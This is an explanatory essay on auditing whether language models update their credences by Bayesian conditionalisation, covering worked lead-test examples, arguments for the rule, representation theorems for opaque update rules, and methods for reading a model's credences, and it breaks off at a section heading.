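# Auditing the Belief Updates of Learned AI Systems as Bayesian Conditionalisation

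## What conditionalisation requires and what an audit would check

Bayesian conditionalisation is a rule for changing degrees of belief in response to new evidence. It belongs to Bayesian epistemology, a branch of philosophy that studies how a reasoner's degrees of belief should fit together and change. Some of the field's core ideas go back to a 1763 statistics paper by Thomas Bayes, and the approach is now influential in many areas of science as well as philosophy. More recently, researchers have begun to use the rule as a standard for checking artificial systems that acquire their behaviour through training, especially language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots. Because nobody writes a rule for handling evidence into such a system, an outsider has to give it evidence and observe how it responds. If the responses follow conditionalisation, the outsider can work out in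 advance what the system's degree of belief should be after the evidence, then check whether it matches.

### The rule and a worked case

A credence is the probability, between 0 and 1, that a reasoner assigns to a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the field's two main norms for credences. Probabilism applies to credences at a single time. Over a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, they must be non-negative and sum to 1, and the credence in any proposition must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it holds. Conditionalisation applies to how credences change over time. When a reasoner learns a proposition E and nothing more, it must set its credence in every possibility incompatible with E to zero and scale up the rest by a common factor until they again sum to 1.

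Suppose the owner of a well has a credence of 0.2 that the water contains lead. She has a test strip that turns red for 80% of wells with lead and for 20% of wells without it. Her credences over the four possibilities, before the test and after a red strip, are these:

| Possibility | Before the test | After a red strip |
|---|---|---|
| Lead, strip red | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Lead, strip not red | 0.04 | 0 |
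| No lead, strip red | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| No lead, strip not red | 0.64 | 0 |

Her credence in lead before the evidence, 0.2, is the prior, and her credence after it, 0.5, is the posterior. The likelihood of a hypothesis H on evidence E is the probability of E if H is true, here 0.8 for lead and 0.2 for no lead. Bayes' rule gets from the prior to the posterior without the table:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

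The denominator is the overall probability of a red strip, 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the posterior is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. The same rule has a form in odds, meaning the credence in H divided by the credence in its negation:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and the prior odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 1 to 4. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of 1 to 1, again a credence of 0.5. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each independent piece of evidence adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the prior was.

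The word "exactly" in the rule means that E has to be everything the reasoner learned in the interval. If the owner also heard that her neighbour's well contains lead, 0.5 is no longer the right answer, and an observer who knew only about the strip would wrongly conclude that she had overreacted.

### Credences at one time and credences over time

Bayes' rule follows algebraically from the ratio formula, P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), where P(H | E) is the credence in H on the supposition that E is true. All the quantities in that formula are credences a reasoner holds at one moment, so it does not constrain how her credences change over time. The well owner could hold every number in the "before" column on Monday, see a red strip on Tuesday, and change her credence in H to 0.9. Her credences would obey the probability axioms on both days, but she would violate a separate requirement that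 her new credence in H equal her old credence in H given E. The philosopher Ian Hacking made this point in 1967 and called the requirement the dynamic assumption of Bayesian theory.

A system whose credences in rain and no rain always add up to 1 has passed a test of probabilism, but that test does not check how the system handles evidence. Checking an update requires measuring the system's credences at least twice, once before the evidence and once after.

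### Why follow the rule

The older of the two main arguments for conditionalisation, due to the philosophers David Lewis and Paul Teller, uses bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by the reasoner's own credences but together guarantee a loss; a diachronic Dutch book spreads the bets over time. Suppose the well owner has a settled policy of moving her credence in lead only to 0.4 if the strip turns red, and a bookmaker knows it. Before the test, he sells her a bet for $50 that pays $100 if there is lead, with her money back if the strip does not turn red. The price is fair because her credence in lead given red is 0.5. He also sells her a bet for $3.20 that pays $10 if the strip turns red, which is fair at her credence of 0.32. If the strip turns red, he buys the first bet back for $40, which is fair by her new credence. She loses $10 on the first bet and makes $6.80 on the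 second, a net loss of $3.20. If the strip does not turn red, she gets her $50 back but loses the $3.20 she paid for the second bet. She therefore loses $3.20 either way, and could have worked this out before betting. If her policy had been to move above 0.5, the bookmaker would have reversed the trades, but he has no such scheme against an owner who moves to 0.5.

The second argument concerns epistemic utility, a measure of how well a set of credences represents the world, rather than money. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) proved that, under certain conditions, conditionalisation is the only update rule that maximises expected epistemic utility. The usual measure is accuracy, which can be scored by squared error. A credence of 0.4 in a true proposition then scores 0.6 squared, or 0.36, and lower is better. Before the test, the owner can compare update policies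 by their expected error. Given a red strip, she regards lead and no lead as equally likely, so moving to 0.4 has an expected error of 0.26, while moving to 0.5 has the minimum, 0.25. Over both possible results, conditionalising has an expected error of about 0.118, against 0.16 for ignoring the strip. The main condition on the measure is that it be strictly proper, meaning that someone who holds any given credence expects it to score better than any other. The argument also assumes that the possible pieces of evidence are mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive, and that the reasoner becomes certain of the one she receives.

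Both arguments can be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who loathes the anxiety of gambling may be very confident of a proposition and still reasonably refuse to bet on it, and that a threatened loss of money looks like a practical reason for a rule about belief. The betting argument as given also assumes a policy with one definite response to each piece of evidence, which matters for machines whose outputs are partly random. If an owner moves to 0.4 or 0.6 on the toss of a fair coin when she sees a red strip, and otherwise conditionalises, the bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit, because he cannot know beforehand which way to trade. The accuracy argument still counts against her if her score is averaged over the toss, since both 0.4 and 0.6 have the expected error of 0.26.

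An auditor can compare a system's updates with the rule whether or not these arguments succeed. The arguments matter when the auditor wants to call a departure from the rule a mistake.

### What an audit compares

Here, an audit means an outsider checking whether a system's observed changes in credence fit a stated rule. To check for conditionalisation, the auditor needs a prior, the likelihoods and the evidence. The auditor uses these to compute the reference posterior, which is the credence that Bayes' rule prescribes, and compares it with the system's credence after it receives the evidence. If the prior and likelihoods are the system's own, the audit tests whether the system updates consistently with its own assumptions. If they come from a situation whose true probabilities the auditor knows, the audit also tests whether those assumptions are accurate.

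The denominator in the ordinary form of Bayes' rule sums over every hypothesis, and outside a toy problem nobody can list them all. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) therefore uses the odds form, which compares two hypotheses at a time so that the denominator cancels. It compares the expected update, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, with the observed update, which is the change in the log odds. For a perfect conditionaliser, the two are equal.

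If a system passed such a test across a wide range of cases, someone who knew its present credences and its likelihoods could predict what it would come to believe on reading a given document. Imran and colleagues make the broader claim that a more coherent agent is more predictable to others who have a similar model of the world. They also note a drawback, which is that it is hard to hide information from a system that draws the right conclusions from slight cues. Such a system may infer that it is being evaluated.

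An audit can also detect hidden influences. Suppose a system starts at 0.2 on the well, receives a report of one red strip, and moves to 0.8, when the reference posterior is 0.5. Its odds have gone from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, but the disclosed evidence supports only a factor of 4. A second, independent red strip would have contributed the remaining factor of 4. Perhaps the system had access to a second strip that the auditor did not know about, or perhaps something that isn't evidence, such as the tone of the question, had the same effect. On the usual interpretation, the rule also covers cases where the system learns nothing new. Learning nothing counts as learning a logical truth, which rules out no possibility and so leaves every credence unchanged. Any change between two measurements with no evidence between them is then a violation, although philosophers dispute this interpretation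 because it also forbids changing one's mind by thinking harder about old facts.

The third gain is that separate readings of the prior and the likelihoods help the auditor diagnose a wrong posterior. Suppose the auditor has only the final 0.8 and the report of one red strip. Several faults could each produce that number. The system may have had a prior of 0.5 instead of 0.2, since even odds multiplied by 4 give 4 to 1. It may have had the right prior but taken the strip to be far more reliable than it is, with a likelihood ratio of 16. Or it may have had the right prior and likelihoods but left the prior out of the calculation, a familiar human error. The first fault calls for better background information, the second for better knowledge of test strips, and the third for better reasoning.

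Conditionalisation requires the posterior to follow exactly from the prior and the evidence. Critics have long objected that no human achieves this, and no real system will either. Auditors should therefore decide in advance how much deviation to tolerate, then measure its size and direction.

### As if, by mechanism, and correctly

"The system is Bayesian" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

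The weakest claim is that the system behaves as if it conditionalised, which is all the norm requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credences should change as if the reasoner had zeroed and rescaled them, and other procedures with the same effect are equally acceptable. An audit of inputs and outputs tests this claim, and representation theorems establish which patterns of behaviour qualify.

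A stronger claim is that the system computes Bayes' rule internally, meaning that it contains quantities corresponding to the prior and the likelihoods, and an operation that combines them. A device with a two-line table, "red: 0.5; not red: 0.06", gives the well owner the right posterior (to two decimal places) without multiplying anything. If the device is moved to a district where half the wells contain lead, it still gives 0.5 for a red strip, where the right answer is 0.8. An auditor who tested it only in the first district would not have found this error. The inner workings matter to an auditor mainly because they bear on whether good behaviour in the tested cases will carry over to the rest.

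Calibration is a third property, and conditionalisation does not guarantee it. A system is calibrated if about 70% of the propositions to which it gives a credence of 0.7 are true, and likewise for every other value. A system might have the correct likelihoods for the strip but a prior of 0.001 that any given well contains lead, in a district where one in five wells does. After a red strip, it multiplies its prior odds of 1 to 999 by 4 and arrives at a credence of about 0.004. Half of the wells with red strips in that district contain lead, so the system has applied the rule correctly but its credence is too low by a factor of more than a hundred. Five independent red strips on the same well would raise its credence to just over 0.5, but if its prior had been exactly zero, no number of strips would have changed it. Bayesians have long disagreed about which priors are reasonable, and subjective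 Bayesians hold that any coherent prior is permissible.

A system can also be perfectly calibrated without ever updating. If it answers 0.2 for every well in the district, whatever the strip shows, it is perfectly calibrated, because one well in five does contain lead. But it is less accurate than it could be, with an expected squared error of 0.16, the same as the owner would have had by ignoring her strip. Good calibration scores therefore can't replace an audit of updating, and a system that passes such an audit may still have beliefs that are unsafe to rely on.

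### Where a language model's beliefs would be

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probability of a longer phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. At first, training adjusts them to make the text that actually comes next more probable. The text a user supplies is the prompt.

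Token probabilities offer one way to measure such a system's credences. In an example from Imran and colleagues, the model is given the text "My favourite author is", and the ratio of its probabilities for "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" gives the prior odds. Adding an earlier remark that the speaker prefers reading social observers, then taking the same ratio, gives the posterior odds. The likelihoods come from naming each author first and measuring the probability of the remark about social observers. The surrounding conversation stays fixed. Imran and colleagues call token probabilities a proxy and say it is unclear whether they match the beliefs that would guide a model's actions.

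One of the two ways to give a language model evidence is to put it in the prompt. When the model's predictions change in response to the prompt while its weights stay fixed, this is called in-context learning. It suits an auditor because the same network can be tested afresh any number of times, whereas a person who has seen the evidence cannot go back to her prior. Imran and colleagues used a separate instance of the model for each prior, likelihood and posterior, so that no measurement could affect another.

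The other route is training, which changes the weights and so can change the model's answers in every later conversation. An auditor would then compare credences from two versions of the network, and the evidence may be millions of documents that the auditor has never seen. Training also adjusts the weights towards whatever its objective rewards, which need not be true belief, so a credence may shift between versions without the model having learned any proposition that explains the shift.

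## When an opaque update rule can be represented as conditionalisation

An update rule is opaque if an outsider knows it only from its inputs and outputs. For example, an auditor might be able to read a system's credences perfectly before and after any input, but not know how the system gets from one to the other. Statisticians, philosophers and economists have proved representation theorems that establish when such a rule could amount to conditionalisation. Each theorem gives a condition on the observed credences that holds exactly when some choice of likelihoods would produce the posteriors from the prior by Bayes' rule. These likelihoods need not be accurate or exist within the system.

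### A single change of credence

A single observed change in credences can almost never rule out conditionalisation. Suppose a system has accepted that a well contains lead, and its credences that the source is the pump, the pipes or the ground are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After it processes a long document, they are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Even if the auditor can't find any sentence in the document that would justify this change, the system could still have conditionalised on something.

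The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell answered this kind of question in 1982. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, restates their theorem. A shift from credences P to credences Q is conditioning in some larger space of possibilities if and only if there is a fixed number B such that, for every possibility ω,

Q(ω) ≤ B × P(ω)

The larger space contains extra propositions that the auditor, and perhaps the system, cannot express. The condition is necessary because the overlap of ω with the evidence E has probability P(E) × Q(ω), which cannot exceed P(ω), so Q(ω) is at most P(ω) / P(E). It is also sufficient. If Q(ω) ≤ B × P(ω) for every ω, one can define evidence with probability 1/B by giving each ω the likelihood Q(ω) / (B × P(ω)), which never exceeds 1.

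| Source of the lead | Before (P) | After (Q) | Q / P | Likelihood of the invented evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Pipes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ground | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

The largest ratio is 2.5, so B can be 2.5 and the evidence can have probability 0.4. By Bayes' rule, 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, and dividing each term by 0.4 gives the posterior probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A larger B also works. With B = 5, the evidence has probability 0.2 and every likelihood is half as big. The shift therefore determines the ratios between the likelihoods but not their absolute sizes.

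With finitely many possibilities, a change in credences can be represented as conditionalisation unless it raises a credence from zero. A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so a single change in its token probabilities over a finite list of answers can always be represented this way. With infinitely many hypotheses, a change can fail in other ways. Suppose the lead could enter at joint 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the system moves from P(n) = 2/3ⁿ to Q(n) = 1/2ⁿ. The ratio Q/P is then half of 1.5ⁿ, which grows without limit, so conditionalising on evidence with a probability above zero could not have produced the change.

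A second, later reading adds little if the auditor allows the system to lose old evidence. A system that is certain on Monday that lead is present and certain on Tuesday that it is absent can't have moved from the first belief to the second by conditionalising. But Huttegger shows that both beliefs could come from conditioning the same earlier prior on different evidence each day, provided that the prior gave both possibilities some credence. A language model does something similar when it starts a fresh conversation with a different document in its prompt.

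### Several possible posteriors from one prior

The auditor learns much more by finding out what the system would have believed if the evidence had come out differently. This is easy with a language model, since the auditor can give each fresh copy a different input.

A conditionaliser's prior must be a weighted average of its possible posteriors, with the probability of each piece of evidence as the weight:

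P(H) = P(H | E₁) × P(E₁) + P(H | E₂) × P(E₂) + …

Huttegger also proves the converse. If some set of weights makes the prior a weighted average of the posteriors, then conditioning in a larger space can represent the whole pattern of updates, and the weights are the probabilities of the evidence.

Suppose a system has a prior of 0.5 in some hypothesis and can receive only two inputs, one of which moves it to 0.6 and the other to 0.8. A conditionaliser's prior must equal the average of its possible posteriors, weighted by the probability it gives each input. Any weighted average of 0.6 and 0.8 is at least 0.6, so no choice of likelihoods can represent these updates as conditionalisation from a prior of 0.5.

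Suppose a system gives a hypothesis a prior probability of 0.5, then moves to 0.3 after one input and 0.8 after the other. This update rule can be represented as conditionalisation because the prior is a weighted average of the two posteriors. The weights, which are the probabilities of the two inputs, must be 0.6 and 0.4, since 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5. Bayes' rule then gives the likelihoods. The input that leads to 0.8 has probability 0.8 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.64 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.16 if it is false. The input that leads to 0.3 therefore has probability 0.36 if the hypothesis is true and 0.84 if it is false.

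The economists Shmaya and Yariv (2016) came to these questions from laboratory studies of people. Their *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty* requires the prior to lie strictly inside the region that the posteriors span, according to Noor and Yang's (2026) *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*. With two hypotheses, the prior must lie strictly between the lowest and highest posteriors, unless all the posteriors equal the prior. Huttegger's version allows weights of zero, so a prior of 0.5 with posteriors of 0.5 and 0.8 passes if the second input had no chance of occurring. An auditor who has just supplied that input knows that it can occur, and so will want the strict version.

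Whether posteriors of 0.6 and 0.8 are inconsistent with a prior of 0.5 depends on which inputs the system expected. If it thought it might also receive a third input, which the auditor never sends and which would have lowered its probability to 0.1, then the prior is the average of the three posteriors, each weighted by a third. Any test of updating is therefore also a test of what the subject believes about the experiment. Shmaya and Yariv show that unless the design restricts those beliefs, any behaviour is consistent with standard updating, including behaviour that looks like overconfidence or stubbornness.

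Sometimes the auditor cannot observe a system's prior because every prompt already contains some evidence, but two sets of posteriors can still conflict. Suppose one kind of report leaves the system with a probability of 0.3 or 0.5 for a hypothesis, depending on the report's content, and another kind leaves it with 0.6 or 0.9. A prior must be a weighted average of its possible posteriors, and no number is a weighted average of both pairs, so the two sets cannot share a prior. A 55-cent bet that pays $1 if the hypothesis is true would look bad to the system after every report of the first kind and good after every report of the second. Huttegger uses a result from game theory to show that such a bet exists whenever two sets of posteriors have no common prior.

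Meeting the weighted-average condition shows only that the system could have been learning. The system with posteriors of 0.3 and 0.8 would meet it even if it moved to 0.8 when the question was polite and to 0.3 when the question was rude. In the representation, polite questions would then be four times as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false. Huttegger accepts that the propositions in the larger space may be mathematical artefacts, and claims only that their existence is necessary for rational learning. He applies this to the philosopher Brian Skyrms's example of an automaton whose credences shift for no reason that its engineer can express. Skyrms suggested that the automaton might be conditionalising on propositions in its machine language. By Huttegger's theorem, this is possible only if the shifts meet the weighted-average condition.

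### Adding the system's own forecast

With three or more inputs, the weights are often not unique. Suppose the prior is 0.5 and the posteriors are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. More than one set of weights makes these posteriors average to the prior, and each set implies different likelihoods.

| Posterior | Weight, model A | Likelihood if true / if false | Weight, model B | Likelihood if true / if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
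| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.10 / 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.16 / 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.40 / 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.64 / 0.16 |

The models give each input the same likelihood ratios, and so the same meaning, but differ in how often they predict it will arrive. This difference matters if, for example, the system has to decide whether to pay for a test. *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification* (Bohren and Hauser, 2024) removes the ambiguity by adding a forecast, meaning the probabilities that the system assigns to its possible posteriors before the input arrives.

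A misspecified model here is a set of likelihoods that differs from those of the real process, and the system applies Bayes' rule to it without error. Such a model can account for both an update rule and the system's forecast of its own posteriors if and only if two conditions hold. First, the average posterior under the forecast must equal the prior, which makes the system's credences a martingale under that forecast. Second, the forecast must include every posterior the rule can produce and no others. Together, these conditions imply that the prior lies strictly inside the region spanned by the posteriors.

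The model is unique because each of its likelihoods follows from three quantities that the auditor has already measured:

likelihood of an input under H = posterior in H × forecast probability of that posterior / prior in H

If two inputs lead to the same posterior, the forecast gives only their combined probability. Bohren and Hauser therefore call the model "essentially" unique, since how the probability divides between them does not affect the system's beliefs.

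The well owner's case shows how a forecast can expose an error. Suppose that a red strip moves her from 0.2 to only 0.4, not 0.5, and that she moves correctly to about 0.06 otherwise. Her prior lies between those posteriors, so some model fits her updates. In that model, strips turn red for 83% of wells with lead and 31% of wells without (the true figures are 80% and 20%), or 41% of wells overall. If she does forecast a 41% chance of ending up at 0.4, she is a consistent Bayesian who is wrong about how accurate the strips are.

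But suppose she gives the true frequency of red strips, 32%, as her probability of reaching a posterior of 0.4. Her expected posterior is then about 0.17, lower than her prior of 0.2, so no likelihoods can account for both her rule and her forecast. The same is true if she naively expects to update correctly, because she then predicts a posterior of 0.5 that she never reaches.

Bohren and Hauser distinguish errors in anticipating evidence, which appear in the forecast, from errors in interpreting it, which appear in the update rule. The forecast and the update rule must share the same set of posteriors, but otherwise one places little restriction on the other. Many simple biased rules, however, cannot be represented by any misspecified model with an accurate forecast. In *The Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, an earlier version of their paper, Bohren and Hauser (2023) note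 that where such a model exists, the agent would find nothing inconsistent with it even in infinite data. Such a system could misread evidence indefinitely without finding a reason to stop in its own records.

### Sequences of evidence

The conditions so far apply to one step at a time. A system could multiply its odds by 4 for a red strip in the morning and divide them by 4 for an identical strip in the afternoon, and still have a prior inside the span of its posteriors at both steps. The representation would use different likelihoods each time. To predict the system, the auditor needs the same evidence to have the same effect wherever it appears in the sequence.

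The economist Martin Cripps calls an update rule divisible if taking in two pieces of information together leads to the same posterior as taking them in one after the other. Chauvin (2021), in *Euclidean Properties of Bayesian Updating*, explains that an agent that meets this requirement and a few others becomes Bayesian once an observer translates its credences onto a suitable scale.

Chauvin drops the assumption that beliefs are probabilities. In his example, a woman thinks the risk of her house flooding is "small". After a month of heavy rain she thinks there is "some risk", after six dry months it is "small" again, and after a near-flood it is "real". If we relabel these beliefs as 1%, 3% and 8% and choose suitable likelihoods for each kind of weather, every change follows Bayes' rule. Heavy rain has a likelihood ratio of about 3. Chauvin also describes a man who calls the risk "high"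 after any rainy month and "low" after any dry one. Evidence that changed a Bayesian's belief once would change it again if repeated, but a second rainy month has no effect on this man, so no relabelling will work.

Chauvin proves that, given some regularity assumptions, a relabelling exists exactly when three conditions hold:

- The order in which information arrives makes no difference.
- Different starting beliefs never lead to the same belief after the same information.
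- Repeating a piece of information never brings the agent back to a belief it has already held.

Any rule with a finite number of possible beliefs breaks the third condition. A chatbot that states its confidence in whole percentages has only 101 possible answers, so its answers must eventually stop changing or repeat in a cycle, however well it updates before then. Auditors who rely on these answers have to avoid values near 0% and 100% or allow for rounding.

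The first condition is the easiest to test, and testing it distinguishes two common faults. Suppose a system starts with log odds of 0 (a credence of 0.5) and receives two independent pieces of evidence with log likelihood ratios of +2 and −1. Under uniform under-updating, the system multiplies each log likelihood ratio by 0.8 before adding it to its old log odds. Under base-rate neglect, it multiplies its old log odds by 0.8 at each step and adds the full log likelihood ratio.

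| Rule | Log odds after +2, then −1 | Log odds after −1, then +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionalisation | 1.0 (credence 0.73) | 1.0 (credence 0.73) |
| Uniform under-updating | 0.8 (credence 0.69) | 0.8 (credence 0.69) |
| Base-rate neglect | 0.6 (credence 0.65) | 1.2 (credence 0.77) |

Base-rate neglect gives later evidence more weight, because each new step shrinks everything that came before. It also fails divisibility. If both pieces of evidence arrive together, the system ends at 1.0, so the same two facts can lead to three different credences. An input with no evidence still moves the system towards 0.5. At high priors, the rule can also fail the weighted-average condition. Starting from 0.9, the system ends at 0.87 after weak evidence for the hypothesis, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and at 0.83 after equally weak evidence against it, both below the prior. Bohren and Hauser note that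 such failures disappear if the shrunken prior is the one the agent actually holds. Here that would be 0.85, which lies between the two posteriors.

Uniform under-updating has none of these problems. An auditor who has measured the factor of 0.8 can predict every later credence exactly, even though the system isn't following the likelihoods it was given. The system may treat all evidence as weaker than stated, or it may conditionalise perfectly on some inner scale and report a compressed version of the result. The second explanation fits because dividing every reported log odds by 0.8 turns the system into a perfect conditionaliser. The auditor can't tell the two apart from the updates alone and would need other evidence, such as how often the system's predictions come true or what risks it takes based on them.

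An order effect counts against conditionalisation only if the order carries no information. For a sequence of observations, this condition is called exchangeability. If the amount of lead in a well changes from month to month, the latest strip should count for more. Some rules for unusual kinds of evidence also depend on order by design. In *Pseudo-Bayesian updating*, Zhao considers an agent who hears statements of the form "A is at least as likely as B" and had never assigned any probability to hearing them. One of his rules moves just enough probability to make the statement true. Suppose someone thinks a die is fair, then hears that a 1 is at least as likely as a 3, 4 or 5 combined. She raises her probability for the 1 to a third and lowers the other three to a ninth each. No credence has more than doubled, so the change easily passes Diaconis and Zabell's test. If she next hears that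 a 3 is at least as likely as a 1, she puts both at two ninths. If she had heard that statement first, it would have changed nothing, because she already believed it, and she would have ended with the 1 at a third.

### Distrust of the stated likelihoods

A system that under-updates may doubt what the auditor has told it. Someone who is told that a strip is 80% reliable but suspects the true figure is lower should update less than 80% implies. But if auditors can appeal to distrust whenever a system misses the reference posterior, no result can count against the system. Noor and Yang work out what pattern distrust would produce in the data.

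Noor and Yang's test depends on a property called Homogeneity. Under Bayes' rule with stated likelihoods, only the likelihood ratios matter, so making an input a thousand times rarer under every hypothesis leaves the posterior unchanged. Distrust violates this property, because rare messages raise doubts about their source. In their example, a family member texts to ask for money with probability 2/3 if they need it and 1/3 if they don't. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. The likelihood ratio is 2 in both cases, but the acquaintance's request looks much more like a scam.

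Suppose the recipient starts with a credence of 0.5 that the supposed sender needs money, and allows a 1% chance that the real sender is a scammer, who always asks for money whether or not the supposed sender needs it. A request from the family member raises her credence to 0.66, close to the 0.67 she would reach with complete trust. A request from the acquaintance leaves it at 0.50, because she now puts the chance that the text is genuine at about 1.5%. A uniform under-updater with a factor of 0.8 would move to about 0.64 in both cases.

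Noor and Yang prove that if a rule keeps the other properties on their list of those that characterise Bayesian updating and gives up only Homogeneity, it is equivalent to Bayes' rule with the likelihoods

τ × stated likelihood + (1 − τ) × alternative likelihood

where τ is the system's degree of trust and the alternative likelihoods are its theory of what happens if the stated ones are wrong. If the system also treats at least one stated set of likelihoods as uninformative, the data determine τ uniquely, and the alternative too whenever trust is incomplete. Noor and Yang also report that Homogeneity holds in several well-known models of non-Bayesian updating. An auditor can therefore scale down all the likelihoods of an input by the same factor and see whether the posterior moves. If it does, distrust is a live explanation. If under-updating continues unchanged, distrust of this form does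 not explain it.

The theorem needs at least four hypotheses, and it assumes that τ and the alternative stay fixed while the auditor varies the stated likelihoods. This assumption can fail. Someone trying to raise a listener's credence in a hypothesis will send whichever message supports it, so if the auditor reverses what the messages mean, the listener's alternative theory has to change too. A listener might also trust a modest claim about a test more than an extravagant one. The auditor should therefore keep the variations small and similar in kind.

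### Choosing the evidence proposition

All of these tests assume that the auditor knows what the evidence was. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens one of the other two doors to reveal a goat, choosing at random if both have goats. He opens door 3. The contestant's credence in door 1 rises from 1/3 to 1/2 if she conditionalises on "the car is not behind door 3", but stays at 1/3 if she conditionalises on "the host opened door 3". This is because the host opens door 3 half the time if the car is behind door 1 and always if it is behind door 2, so door 2 is now twice as likely as door 1.

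The second answer is right. "The host opens door 2" and "the host opens door 3" are mutually exclusive and cover every case, so they form a partition. "No car behind door 2" and "no car behind door 3" overlap, since both are true when the car is behind door 1. A contestant who conditionalises on these would raise their credence in door 1 from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever door the host opened, which violates the weighted-average condition. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield showed in 2017 that when the possible pieces of evidence do not form a partition, the policy with the greatest expected accuracy is to conditionalise on having learned E, which can differ from conditionalising on E itself.

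For a language model, the evidence is that its prompt contained a certain message. Suppose an auditor tests the well with three strips and, whenever at least one turns red, tells the system only "a strip turned red". At least one strip will turn red for 99% of wells with lead and 49% of wells without, so the message has a likelihood ratio of about 2. A system that knows how the auditor chooses messages should raise its probability of lead from 0.2 to 0.34. An auditor who instead used the ratio for a single red strip, which is 4, would expect 0.5 and mark the correct answer as under-updating.

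The auditor has to choose the evidence proposition before seeing the response. Otherwise, the auditor can explain a posterior of 0.34 by saying that the system allowed for selective reporting, 0.5 by saying that it took the message at face value, and 0.8 by saying that it assumed there was a second strip. Because each explanation is chosen to fit the response, the response cannot show that the explanation is wrong.

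In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey states a condition that can serve as a partial check on a proposed piece of evidence E. A change of credences is conditioning on E exactly when the new credence in E is 1 and all credences given E are the same as before. Suppose the well owner has a credence of 0.5 in lead given a red strip, becomes certain that the strip is red, and then has a credence of 0.6 in lead. Her credence in lead given red has changed, so she can't have conditionalised on "the strip is red" alone. Jeffrey proposed a different rule for changes that leave her uncertain whether the strip is red, such as those caused by a glimpse in poor light.

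An agent may also be unable to tell what its own evidence is. Huttegger discusses a case in which you recognise your friend if they come in, but if a stranger comes in, you can't tell whether it is your friend. If your credence that it is your friend starts at 0.5, it rises to 1 when your friend comes in and stays at 0.5 when a stranger does, so it can never fall. Huttegger takes such results as a reason, though not a decisive one, to doubt that these are genuine cases of learning. The philosopher Michael Cohen uses "opaque update" for a related situation, in which the agent is unsure how it will update. An update can be opaque in this sense even if an observer understands the agent completely.

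### What an audit needs

Even with perfect readings of credences, an auditor needs the following before concluding that a system does or does not conditionalise:

- A list of the hypotheses and of every input the system might receive, written before the first test. Exactly one input on the list must occur, and each entry should describe the system receiving a message, including how the auditor chooses what to send.
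- The system's prior, from the same starting state that later receives each input. If no prior is available, two different sets of inputs whose posteriors the auditor can compare.
- The posterior for every input on the list, including those that ought to lower the credence.
- The system's own probability for each input, or its forecast of its posteriors.
- Likelihoods from some source other than the posteriors under test. They must stay the same at every prior and at every step of a sequence.
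- The same evidence in different orders and all at once, along with a reason to think that the order carries no information.
- At least one pair of tests with equal likelihood ratios but very different absolute likelihoods, to check for distrust.
- Inputs that contain no evidence, such as a change of tone or a repeated question, to confirm that the credence stays where it was.

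## How a learned system's credences are read

To apply the conditions for treating an opaque update rule as conditionalisation, an auditor needs the system's credences before and after each input. With a language model, the auditor has to obtain these through a procedure called elicitation, and different elicitation procedures can give different numbers for the same proposition. An auditor who doesn't know how large those differences are may mistake a change in the reading for a change in the credence.

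### Token probabilities and stated percentages

The most direct method is to read the probabilities the model gives to possible answers. The auditor asks the model a question with a one-word answer, such as "Does this well contain lead?", and records the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. These rarely sum to 1, because the model gives some probability to other tokens, so the auditor usually divides each by their sum.

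The probability of one proposition may be split among several wordings. Suppose the auditor asks which metal is in the water and the model gives 0.3 to "lead", 0.1 to "Lead" and 0.1 to "Pb". An auditor who reads only the first would record 0.3 instead of 0.5. If a later document uses chemical symbols and probability moves from "lead" to "Pb", the auditor would record a fall in credence although only the wording had changed. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, reduced this problem by asking yes/no questions and adding up the probabilities of every variant of "yes" and "no" among the 100 likeliest tokens. For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, these variants typically captured about 97% of the probability. But for questions about whether one of two labels applied, they captured less than 80% in three cases out of ten.

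The most likely first token may also differ from the answer the model would write in a full reply. This matters most for models that reason in text before answering, because their first-token probabilities are computed before any of that reasoning.

Alternatively, the auditor can ask the model to state a probability. This works with any chatbot and lets the model reason first, but the stated probabilities can be very coarse. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B for 960 probabilities, it used only eight values, and 70% of its answers were either 0.05 or 0.95. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 should raise a credence of 0.05 to about 0.07, but a model that answers this coarsely may well report 0.05 both before and after seeing it.

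### Repeated samples and choices

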